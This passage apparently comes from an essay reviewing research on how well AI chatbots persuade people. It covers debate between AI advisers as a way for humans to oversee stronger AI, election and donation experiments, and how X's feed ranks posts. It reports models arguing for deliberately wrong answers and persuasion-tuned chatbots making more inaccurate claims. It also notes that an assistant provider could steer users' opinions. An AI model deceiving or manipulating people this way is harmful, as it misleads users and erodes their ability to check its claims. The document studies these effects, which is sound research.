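People might judge claims more carefully when they have money at stake, which participants in the studies of conspiracy theories did not. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone, and others chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for steering them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

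Quiz takers working alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points when Claude argued for the right answers and fell by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in each direction. Deceptive arguments seem to have changed accuracy at least as much as truthful ones, but there were also more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Of every 100 answers, about 30 would have been wrong without advice, and Claude's truthful arguments corrected a net 12 of them, or 41 per cent. About 70 would have been right, and its deceptive arguments spoiled a net 15, or 22 per cent. By this measure, the truthful arguments were about twice as effective. Jones and colleagues' results would predict this, because the quiz takers already knew many of the answers.

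The advantage did not make quiz takers more accurate overall when they heard a single persuader who was as likely to be wrong as right. Their accuracy averaged 68.8 per cent across Claude's truthful and deceptive conversations and 70.2 per cent across the human persuaders'. People working alone also averaged 70.2 per cent.

Quiz takers grew warier of Claude as they went on. Its success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, but its success with right answers hardly changed. People were also less likely to follow it after a question on which they had stayed sure of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. They could tell it was wrong only on questions they already knew well. In a second study, with a quiz that included personal finance questions, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers and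 raised it by 8.3 points when it argued for right ones.

The researchers looked for what made Claude more persuasive than people. They found that it used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often, and that using these words was correlated with persuading people. The correlation may only reflect something else in Claude's style, but someone who is lying can use such words as easily as anyone else.

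### Two opposed advisers

Milton imagined truth and falsehood meeting in an open encounter before an audience, so the closest test puts two opposed persuaders before the same judge. Such tests come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. They assumed it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

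*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the mixed results of early experiments. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters see a text that the judge could not, and found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues one side. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar set-up and found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that year that without a hidden text, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly. Debate seemed to help mainly when the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

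These experiments tested reading comprehension and similar skills, whereas Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people had already taken sides. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged whether factual claims were true, such as claims about how well homemade cloth masks block viruses. In half of the 896 sessions, a judge questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides for three rounds. In the other half, the judge questioned one copy, which was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The AI systems had reference sources to cite in both set-ups.

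Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about, such as 3D bioprinting and mirror molecules, so that about half the human judges would start with the wrong general idea. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in turns of up to 100 words, and each judge saw only one debate. The table shows how often judges in the two experiments were right before and after hearing the arguments. Rahman and colleagues' figures can also be split by whether the lone adviser was right.

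| Experiment | What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposed advisers | 63% | 70% |
| | One adviser, right or wrong at random | 61% | 60% |
| | Only the sessions where that adviser was right | 62% | 84% |
| | Only the sessions where that adviser was wrong | 61% | 37% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposed advisers | 41% | 58% |
| | One adviser | 51% | 49% |

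Debate improved judgement in both experiments, but consultancy, in which judges hear only one adviser, did not. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the judges who saw a debate started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so some of their improvement may be a return to chance. Afterwards they were only about 9 points ahead of the consultancy group. Rahman and colleagues found a 10-point lead for debate, which is stronger evidence because their two groups started almost level and, although there were fewer judges, each judged several claims.

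The debates met few of Alexander's conditions. Each AI system argued for its assigned side and did not try to find out whether it was wrong. But Alexander was thinking of two people trying to change each other's minds, while in these experiments the aim was to persuade only the judge. The judges benefited from the debates, as Mill expected bystanders to benefit from a contest between partisans.

### Why a second voice helps

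Judges in the table did best when they heard a lone adviser who told the truth, answering correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for debate. Hearing both sides is better than hearing one only because a judge cannot tell in advance whether a lone adviser is truthful. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, half of the judges who had been right gave up their answer when a lone adviser argued against it, including 60 per cent of those with mainstream views.

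The figures can also be used to estimate how reliable a single source has to be before people do better by listening to it alone than by hearing a debate. If a lone adviser argues for the truth in a share p of cases, the judge is right in about 37 + 47p per cent of them, using the rounded rates in the table. This equals the 70 per cent achieved by debate if p is about 0.7. People whose doctor or encyclopedia is right more than seven times in ten would therefore gain little from also hearing an opponent who always argues the other side. The calculation assumes that judges react to an adviser in the same way whatever its record, which is roughly what Jones and colleagues found when people got no feedback. Sources of unknown or doubtful reliability, including chatbots with hidden sponsors, need an opponent.

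Debate worked mostly by keeping people from being misled. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9 per cent of sessions with debate and 23 per cent with a lone adviser. The sceptics showed no clear difference on this measure. Judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it about as often in either set-up. Those who had been very confident of the wrong answer did slightly better with a lone adviser, although chance could explain that. A judge who is wrong has the most to gain from hearing only the truth, and in a debate the other adviser gives him reasons to keep his answer.

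Jones and colleagues found that people resist a falsehood if they already know enough about the subject. In a debate, the opponent can provide the missing knowledge. For example, if a mask study is irrelevant and the judge can't tell, the other adviser has every reason to say so. This may explain why debate gave the most protection to judges with little confidence in their first answer. Among those whose first answer was right, 41 per cent switched to the wrong one with a lone adviser, compared with 12 per cent with debate.

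Hearing both sides also made people's confidence more realistic. Researchers measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between someone's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying "50 per cent".

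### Panels that discuss the verdict

In public life people usually talk about a debate after hearing it, and discussion helped the students with the logic puzzles. But when Carro and colleagues had small groups discuss a debate they had read, accuracy did not improve. It was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after it. Majority votes among people who had not talked to one another worked better. The majority was right 63 per cent of the time after the debate, up from 43 per cent before it, and a vote that gave confident people more weight reached 65 per cent. The difference from the puzzles probably lies in the questions, since a group of strangers cannot work out by talking whether the US Army funds research on printing human tissue.

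Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to panels of AI judges, which discussed their verdicts after reading each debate. They instructed each judge to start with either a true or a false general belief about the subject. In panels made up of three copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was right. Minority judges that had started from the true belief switched more often, which should worry people who rely on discussion to spread the truth. They gave up their answer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those that had started from the false belief. In panels of seven, the figures were 17 and 9 per cent.

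The gap is weak evidence that falsehood persuades better. It was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the judges' confidence, and some models may have been more stubborn in following the instruction to hold a false belief. It also reversed in panels that mixed five models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges with the true belief gave way 11 per cent of the time, and those with the false belief 28 per cent. No one has shown that groups of people behave like these panels. But if many people consult the same AI assistant before they talk to each other, they may share its errors, and their agreement will then be weak evidence of who is right.

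AI judges gained much less from the debates than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent when it judged without any planted belief, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training.

### What the experimenters arranged

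In both experiments, the two sides had the same number of turns, the same reference sources or general knowledge, and the same model, so they were equal in skill and volume. An open market does not guarantee this equality, and people outside a laboratory are unlikely to meet ideas under such conditions.

By Rahman and colleagues' figures, people who hear both sides of a question end up right 70 per cent of the time, those who hear only the wrong side 37 per cent, and those who hear no arguments 63 per cent. If more than about one person in five hears only the wrong side and everyone else hears both, the public as a whole ends up less accurate than if it had heard no arguments. The real threshold will vary with the subject and the skill of the speakers, but a manipulator does not have to reach most people to offset what the rest gain from open debate.

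The judges were also paid to stay until the end of the argument, and each claim took them about 11 minutes. Most had no reason to avoid either side, whereas the partisans Frimer studied paid to do so. Rahman and colleagues' Covid sceptics are the best evidence that reluctance to listen matters more than inability to learn. Their accuracy rose from 62 to 69 per cent in the debates, as much as the other judges' did. But they had volunteered for the task, and the researchers had picked all 68 judges from 650 candidates.

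Finally, every question had a right answer that the researchers could check, and one side in every debate argued for it. Carro and colleagues avoided politically divisive subjects partly because these often have no agreed answer against which to mark a judge. The experiments therefore cannot show whether debate improves people's opinions on how much risk a country should accept from nuclear power, or on whether privatisation is fair. They also leave out disputes in which both sides are wrong, where a judge who can choose only between their answers cannot be right, and disputes in which both sides prefer to keep quiet about the same fact, as Gentzkow and Kamenica's cigarette makers would.

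## AI systems that out-argue people

The two sides in those debates were evenly matched. Outside a laboratory, one side's advocate may write five times as much as the other's in a fraction of the time. Mill expected bystanders to learn from partisans because each could answer the other, which works only if the slower one can keep up.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, investigated which features of an AI system make it persuasive. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured how much higher participants' average agreement with the position was, on a scale from 0 to 100, than that of a control group. The table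 shows how much various changes added to this effect.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies, with open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a bare instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
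| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

Model size and tailoring mattered least, though they are often people's main concerns. The researchers told the model what each person thought and why, and trained it on personal data, but no method of tailoring added as much as one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found the same for interactive messages. This conflicts with the first row of the table, so the benefit of conversation may depend on how a model uses it.

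The training that developers give a base model, which only predicts text, so that it can follow instructions and hold a conversation mattered more. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in this later training. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, matching the earlier GPT-4o. Methods of this kind made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive.

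The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points from simply telling it to persuade. Appealing to the listener's own moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws people out with sympathetic questions. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, told newer models to use facts and evidence, the instruction made little difference to three of them and reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13.

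Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with professionals' ratings, rated 81 per cent of all claims accurate. But when the later version of GPT-4o was told to support its arguments with facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from their results that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the experiments made fewer than 6, with 16 per cent inaccurate.

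The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. David Rand, one of the researchers, offers a simpler explanation for the falsehoods in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He says that a chatbot that has to supply enough facts will "eventually" run out of good ones and use worse ones.

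### Against champions and professionals

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of increasingly skilled people. They collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. In three of the four experiments, the conversations were about one of ten British policy questions, while the control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

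| Human persuaders | Their own effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance.

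The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited its messages to roughly 50 words and slowed it to roughly 90 seconds per message. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the experiment can't show which of them matters more.

The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and still tied with an AI that made 12. Confident language doesn't explain the AI's lead. In the earlier quiz experiments, Claude's success was associated with words such as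 "completely", but here the AI used fewer of them than the human persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers came from a British firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. After talking with one of them or with Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

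These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered people a new bonus after four and a half months, the earlier conversations with canvassers or the AI had no detectable effect on their donations. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations in the last days before a vote, when there is least time for the discussion that Brandeis's remedy depends on.

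### More claims than anyone can check

Suppose the water company runs a chatbot that makes 22 claims per conversation, 7 of them false, which is close to Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate for the most persuasive combination. Suppose also that an honest opponent can check a claim in three minutes, which is optimistic for claims about obscure statistics. He doesn't know which claims are false, so he has to check all 22, which takes 66 minutes. If the conversation lasts nine minutes, he can check only three claims in that time and will find about one false claim on average. If the company holds 10,000 such conversations in a week and the claims differ each time, checking them all takes 11,000 hours, or more than 300 people working full time.

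A critic has less to check if the chatbot repeats itself, because one check then covers many conversations, provided the critic can see them. Critics can also use AI. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims by machine in their 2025 study, so outright falsehoods need not overwhelm a well-equipped critic. But this doesn't help when a chatbot misleads by selecting true facts, and the results still have to reach the person who heard the argument.

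Most people will not notice false claims on their own. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

An opponent could instead stop checking and make more claims. Honest advocates would then have an advantage only if being truthful gave them more material. An honest advocate with ten good facts may face a dishonest one with ten good facts and twenty invented ones. If the link of 0.3 points per claim held over that range, the dishonest advocate would be six points ahead. The honest one could win on a subject with so much evidence that neither runs out, but on a new or obscure subject a fabricator can always say more.

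### What it costs to change a vote

Hause Lin and colleagues published the best-known experiments on real elections in *Nature* in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

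Here too, the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although every chatbot had instructions to be factual. It also notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

Sceptics can accept these results and still doubt that chatbots will swing elections. Opinions moved, but Science News reports that the US chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that only about a third of the US effect remained a month later. They add that in real political settings, people encounter many competing messages and can choose whether to talk to a chatbot.

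Few people choose to talk to persuasive chatbots. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), later published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages.

They then estimated the cost of winning one supporter. Without the $1 offer, each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents for computing. Their survey experiments suggested that a conversation raised support by about 5 percentage points a month later, or one new supporter for every 20 conversations, so each supporter cost about $74. Recruiting through a paid survey site reduced this to $48. For traditional campaigning, they assumed that one in 2,000 showings of an unskippable YouTube advert wins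 a supporter, which comes to $100 at about 5 cents per showing. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published version's range for chatbots as $48 to $75.

These figures seem to favour chatbots, but they depend on how much of each method's effect is assumed to survive outside a survey. People in a survey have to watch an advert, so its effect will be smaller in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. They used 1 per cent for adverts and 100 per cent for chatbots. With 14 per cent for adverts, the cost per supporter falls from $100 to about $7, far below the chatbots' $48. If chatbots also kept only 14 per cent of their effect, they would cost $340 or more per supporter.

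Newer chatbots may persuade better than earlier ones. In the 2025 study, chatbots and adverts had about the same effect, but when Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the comparison with later models, conversations raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advert. The models may not be the only reason for the change, because the chatbots in the earlier study wrote about 280 words per conversation, following instructions based on sympathetic canvassing, while the later ones wrote about 610.

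A better chatbot does not solve the problem of finding an audience, because nearly all of the estimated $3.68 was spent on getting someone to talk. But the estimate applies only to campaigns that have to buy attention. A company that runs a popular assistant already has millions of users and could steer their opinions at almost no extra cost.

Suspicion can also make a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. Such suspicion offers some protection against partisan chatbots, but here it helped people keep their mistakes, because the chatbot was defending the consensus among economists. Merely disclosing that a speaker is an AI system seems to make little difference. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 study,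 a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was an AI or a human.

### When both sides have the same tools

Defenders of open competition can reply that AI will help every side's advocates equally, so the better case will still win. Some of the evidence supports them. Extra training made a small, free model as persuasive as one of the leading ones, and a conversation costs a few cents in computing. The leading models are also fairly close to one another in persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le compared four models with the advert, and on the immigration question the most persuasive model raised support by 22 points and the least persuasive by 19. A small charity could therefore afford an AI advocate nearly as persuasive as a political party's.

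Equally persuasive AI systems can cancel each other out on average without correcting anyone. Suppose 1,000 residents start with an average opinion of 50 on privatising the water supply. Each side's chatbot talks to a different 500 residents and moves them 10 points towards its side. The average is still 50, but half the residents are at 60 and half at 40, and nobody has heard both sides. Rahman and colleagues' judges gained from hearing opposed advisers, not from hearing one at random, so residents benefit only if both chatbots reach the same people.

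Equal tools may not have equal effects either. In the US election experiment, the Harris chatbot moved opposing voters more than twice as far as the Trump chatbot did. Access also depends on the few companies that build the best models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out (2026) that such a company could decide which positions its models will argue for, and so tilt a contest in which both sides are its customers. GPT-5.2's reluctance to promote conspiracy theories was a welcome example, but a company could use the same power on an ordinary political question.

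An honest side also cannot invent claims. This may be a small handicap when it is right and has plenty of evidence. Costello and colleagues found that requiring a chatbot to be truthful hardly weakened its arguments against conspiracy theories. The handicap matters much more when a rumour appears the night before a vote, because an honest opponent cannot rebut it until someone has investigated.

The reply is weakest where nobody is paid to argue the other side. Suppose privatisation would bring the water company £2 million and cost each of 20,000 residents £100, so the gains and losses are equal. The company could sensibly spend £100,000 on persuasion, while a resident would spend at most £100 and would prefer a neighbour to do it. Cheap AI narrows this gap, since one volunteer could set up a chatbot that argues against the company, but the volunteer would still have to pay for people's attention.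 Better advocates also will not bring up something that both sides would rather keep quiet about, as Gentzkow and Kamenica's cigarette makers would.

### The adverts of the 2026 midterms

Two parties that can buy the same tools may use them unevenly, as the US midterm elections of November 2026 showed. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that spending on promoting such adverts was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections, and that groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90 per cent of the adverts. *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos, betting that voters' dislike of fakery would make the videos a liability for their opponents.

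The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had counted 220 adverts made at least partly with AI by mid-October (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI. Some were too absurd to pass as real footage. One for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed his opponent James Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis to include six genders. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) suggests that getting people to watch and share such videos may have become as important to campaigns as changing minds.

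Talarico won, although he was among the candidates who appeared in the most deepfakes, or fabricated videos. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. But election results are weak evidence of what adverts do. According to Vargiu and Nai, political advertising usually shifts votes by less than one percentage point, which is too little to detect in a single result. Without the videos, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if voters disliked them. To find out, researchers would have to show the adverts to some voters and not to others, and no such study seems to have appeared by early December.

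The adverts also used a weaker kind of persuasion than the experiments did, because a video cannot answer a viewer's objections or produce 37 claims in 14 minutes. The Genesis advert was also public, so Talarico's campaign could see it and respond. The campaign could not have done so if a chatbot had made the same accusation in thousands of private conversations.

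## Feeds and chatbots that decide which ideas are seen

Talarico's campaign could not ensure that voters who saw the Genesis advert also saw the campaign's reply. The marketplace argument depends on rival ideas reaching the same people. In Milton's time a licenser could prevent this by refusing to let a book be printed. Almost anyone can publish now, but few posts appear near the top of anyone's screen, and software usually determines which ones do.

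### How a feed ranks posts

Most large feeds use engagement optimisation, which ranks content by the predicted chance that users will click, reply, share or stay. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its default feed, "For You". The version that X (2026) described in May works in five steps.

1. It gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts by strangers that resemble what the user has responded to before.
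2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
3. For each remaining post, a model estimates the chance that this user will take each of 15 actions, from liking and replying to muting the author or reporting the post. It bases these estimates on the user's past behaviour.
4. It multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results. It then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of strangers' posts.
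5. It sorts the posts by score, keeps the highest and removes any that it classes as spam or as too violent.

The formula in the fourth step is

score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ,

where P₁ is the predicted chance of the first action and w₁ is its weight. Actions that suggest dislike, such as muting, have negative weights.

In early December 2026, Mick, an X user who studies each release of the code, listed many of the weights in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The table applies four of them to an invented case. Two residents of the town voting on its water supply have each posted about it. A third resident follows them both, and they follow her. One post falsely says that the council has already signed the sale in secret. The other says that the council has signed nothing and gives the date of the vote. The percentages are invented chances that the third resident will take each action.

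| Action | Weight | False post | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 8% | 10% |
| Reply, between people who follow each other | 20 | 6% | 1% |
| Copy the link to pass on | 20 | 2% | 1% |
| Tap "not interested" | −55.72 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Score | | 1.10 | 0.19 |

The false post's score is 0.708 × 0.08 + 20 × 0.06 + 20 × 0.02 − 55.72 × 0.01, or 1.10. The resident is more likely to like the correction, but the false post scores nearly six times as much because she is more likely to reply to it. The formula doesn't measure truth, and it counts an angry reply the same as a grateful one, so when people argue with a false post, the system learns to predict replies to similar posts.

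The large negative weights do limit this. If the chance that she would tap "not interested" on the false post rose above about 2.6 per cent, the correction would rank higher. But someone outraged by a claim may prefer to argue with it rather than dismiss it.

X has also built labels for posts that push people to reply, and according to Mick, X says it ignores predicted replies to labelled posts. That would cut the false post's score to −0.10. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that the labels already affect the ranking. Even if they do, they target posts that ask for replies, and a post can provoke hundreds without asking for any.

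### What the published code reveals

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released the code for its current system on 20 January 2026, after Elon Musk had promised an updated release every four weeks. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that an early release seemed to leave out the weights, without which nobody could tell why certain posts were so prominent. X added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* says X also announced a feature to show users whether its ranking systems had affected their posts.

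The weights change often. In August, copying a link counted for 40 times as much as a like, but by Mick's figures it counted for about 28 times as much in December. The penalty for "not interested" rose from 43.2 to 55.72 points over the same months. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* found a high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula too, and warned that platforms adjust such numbers frequently. The 2023 weights made a predicted reply worth 27 likes. Outsiders can now read the rules, which most platforms don't allow, but they can't see what the model predicted for a particular person.

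Some design choices affect counterspeech more than any ranking weight does. X scores each post separately so that posts cannot affect one another's scores and the system can store and reuse the results. A correction therefore scores no higher for answering a claim that the same reader saw an hour earlier.

Mick also reports that the feed shows strangers only original posts, never replies. A critic who replies to a false post can reach people who open it, but not strangers who read it in their feeds and scroll on. To reach them, the critic has to write a separate post and hope it scores well with the same people. The feed also drops posts after 48 hours, so an accurate article from last month cannot resurface to counter a new rumour unless somebody posts it again. Notes on the disputed post itself avoid these problems but have others.

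### More ideas than attention

Even a feed without ranking could not show everyone everything. In 2012 Lilian Weng and colleagues built a simple model of the consequences. Each user in a network like Twitter's has a screen of recent messages from the people they follow and a memory of what they have posted. At each step a user either posts a new idea or passes on one from the screen or memory, and older messages drop out of sight.

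In a model by Weng and colleagues, no idea is better than any other, yet a few spread very widely and most vanish almost at once, as hashtags did on Twitter. They could reproduce this pattern only by combining limited attention with a realistic network, in which some users have far more followers than others. An idea's popularity may therefore be no evidence of its merit, which is a problem for Holmes's test of truth.

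The model leaves out quality, but a rough calculation can include it. People can read only so much, so the average idea cannot keep gaining more than one new sharer for each existing one. Suppose each sharer of a good idea brings in 1.2 new sharers on average and each sharer of a weak idea brings in 0.95, with the actual number varying by chance. The good idea still dies out early about 69 per cent of the time. It reaches 100 sharers in about 32 per cent of cases, compared with about 4 per cent for the weak idea.

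A good idea is thus nearly eight times as likely to reach 100 sharers as a weak one. But if people produce 100 weak ideas for every good one, about 13 weak ideas will reach 100 sharers for every good one that does. Most popular ideas are then weak even though competition favours good ones. Language models make this worse if they add more weak ideas than good ones, even if readers judge ideas as well as before.

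### Angrier feeds, not narrower ones

Experiments suggest that ranking favours angry and hostile posts, which is a different problem from the popular worry that it traps people among those who agree with them. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed about 800 American Twitter users on the top ten posts in each user's ranked feed and the ten latest posts from the accounts that user followed. Among the political posts, 62 per cent of those chosen by the ranking expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the latest ones, and 46 per cent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38 per cent.

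The users said that the ranked political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer these posts to the ones in the chronological feed. They slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but the ranking did worst on politics, where people react to posts they would not choose.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, because users engage more with what they disagree with. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports that the effect was stronger for Democrats.

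Users of such a feed do meet rival ideas, so the premise is literally true. But Mill wanted people to hear the other side's case in its most persuasive form, from those who believe it, and a ranking that rewards replies tends to select the version most likely to start a quarrel. Someone who has read fifty insulting posts from the other party may feel they have heard its case, and may then be less willing to listen to a good argument for it.

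Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it also reduced the share of posts from the other side, as one would expect if readers like agreement. A platform that shows people the posts they say they want may therefore expose them to fewer opposing ideas than a platform that provokes them. Neither method ranks posts by whether they help a reader judge a dispute.

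Rival platforms are unlikely to correct this. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, the law professor Stucke discusses an experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who followed 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks in 2022. A browser extension hid toxic posts from a randomly chosen group. Those users spent about 9 per cent less time on Facebook each day and saw fewer adverts. Their own posts also became less toxic, by about 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on X.

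Hiding toxic posts improved the conversation, but users spent less time on the platform and partly made up for it on other sites, including 22 per cent more time on Reddit. A platform that cleans up its feed can expect to lose attention and advertising revenue to platforms that don't. Stucke concludes that another company funded by targeted advertising would only compete with the existing ones to provoke outrage. Goldman and Cox's objection also applies to markets for attention.

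### Whether feeds change minds or only what people see

Changing what people see does not necessarily change what they think. The largest tests of this took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In a study of more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random sample of users to chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language.

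Guess and colleagues found no significant change in the users' political knowledge or in their polarisation, either on the issues or in their feelings about the parties. In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed some Facebook users about a third fewer posts from people and pages on their own political side, and found no detectable change in any of eight measures of their attitudes.

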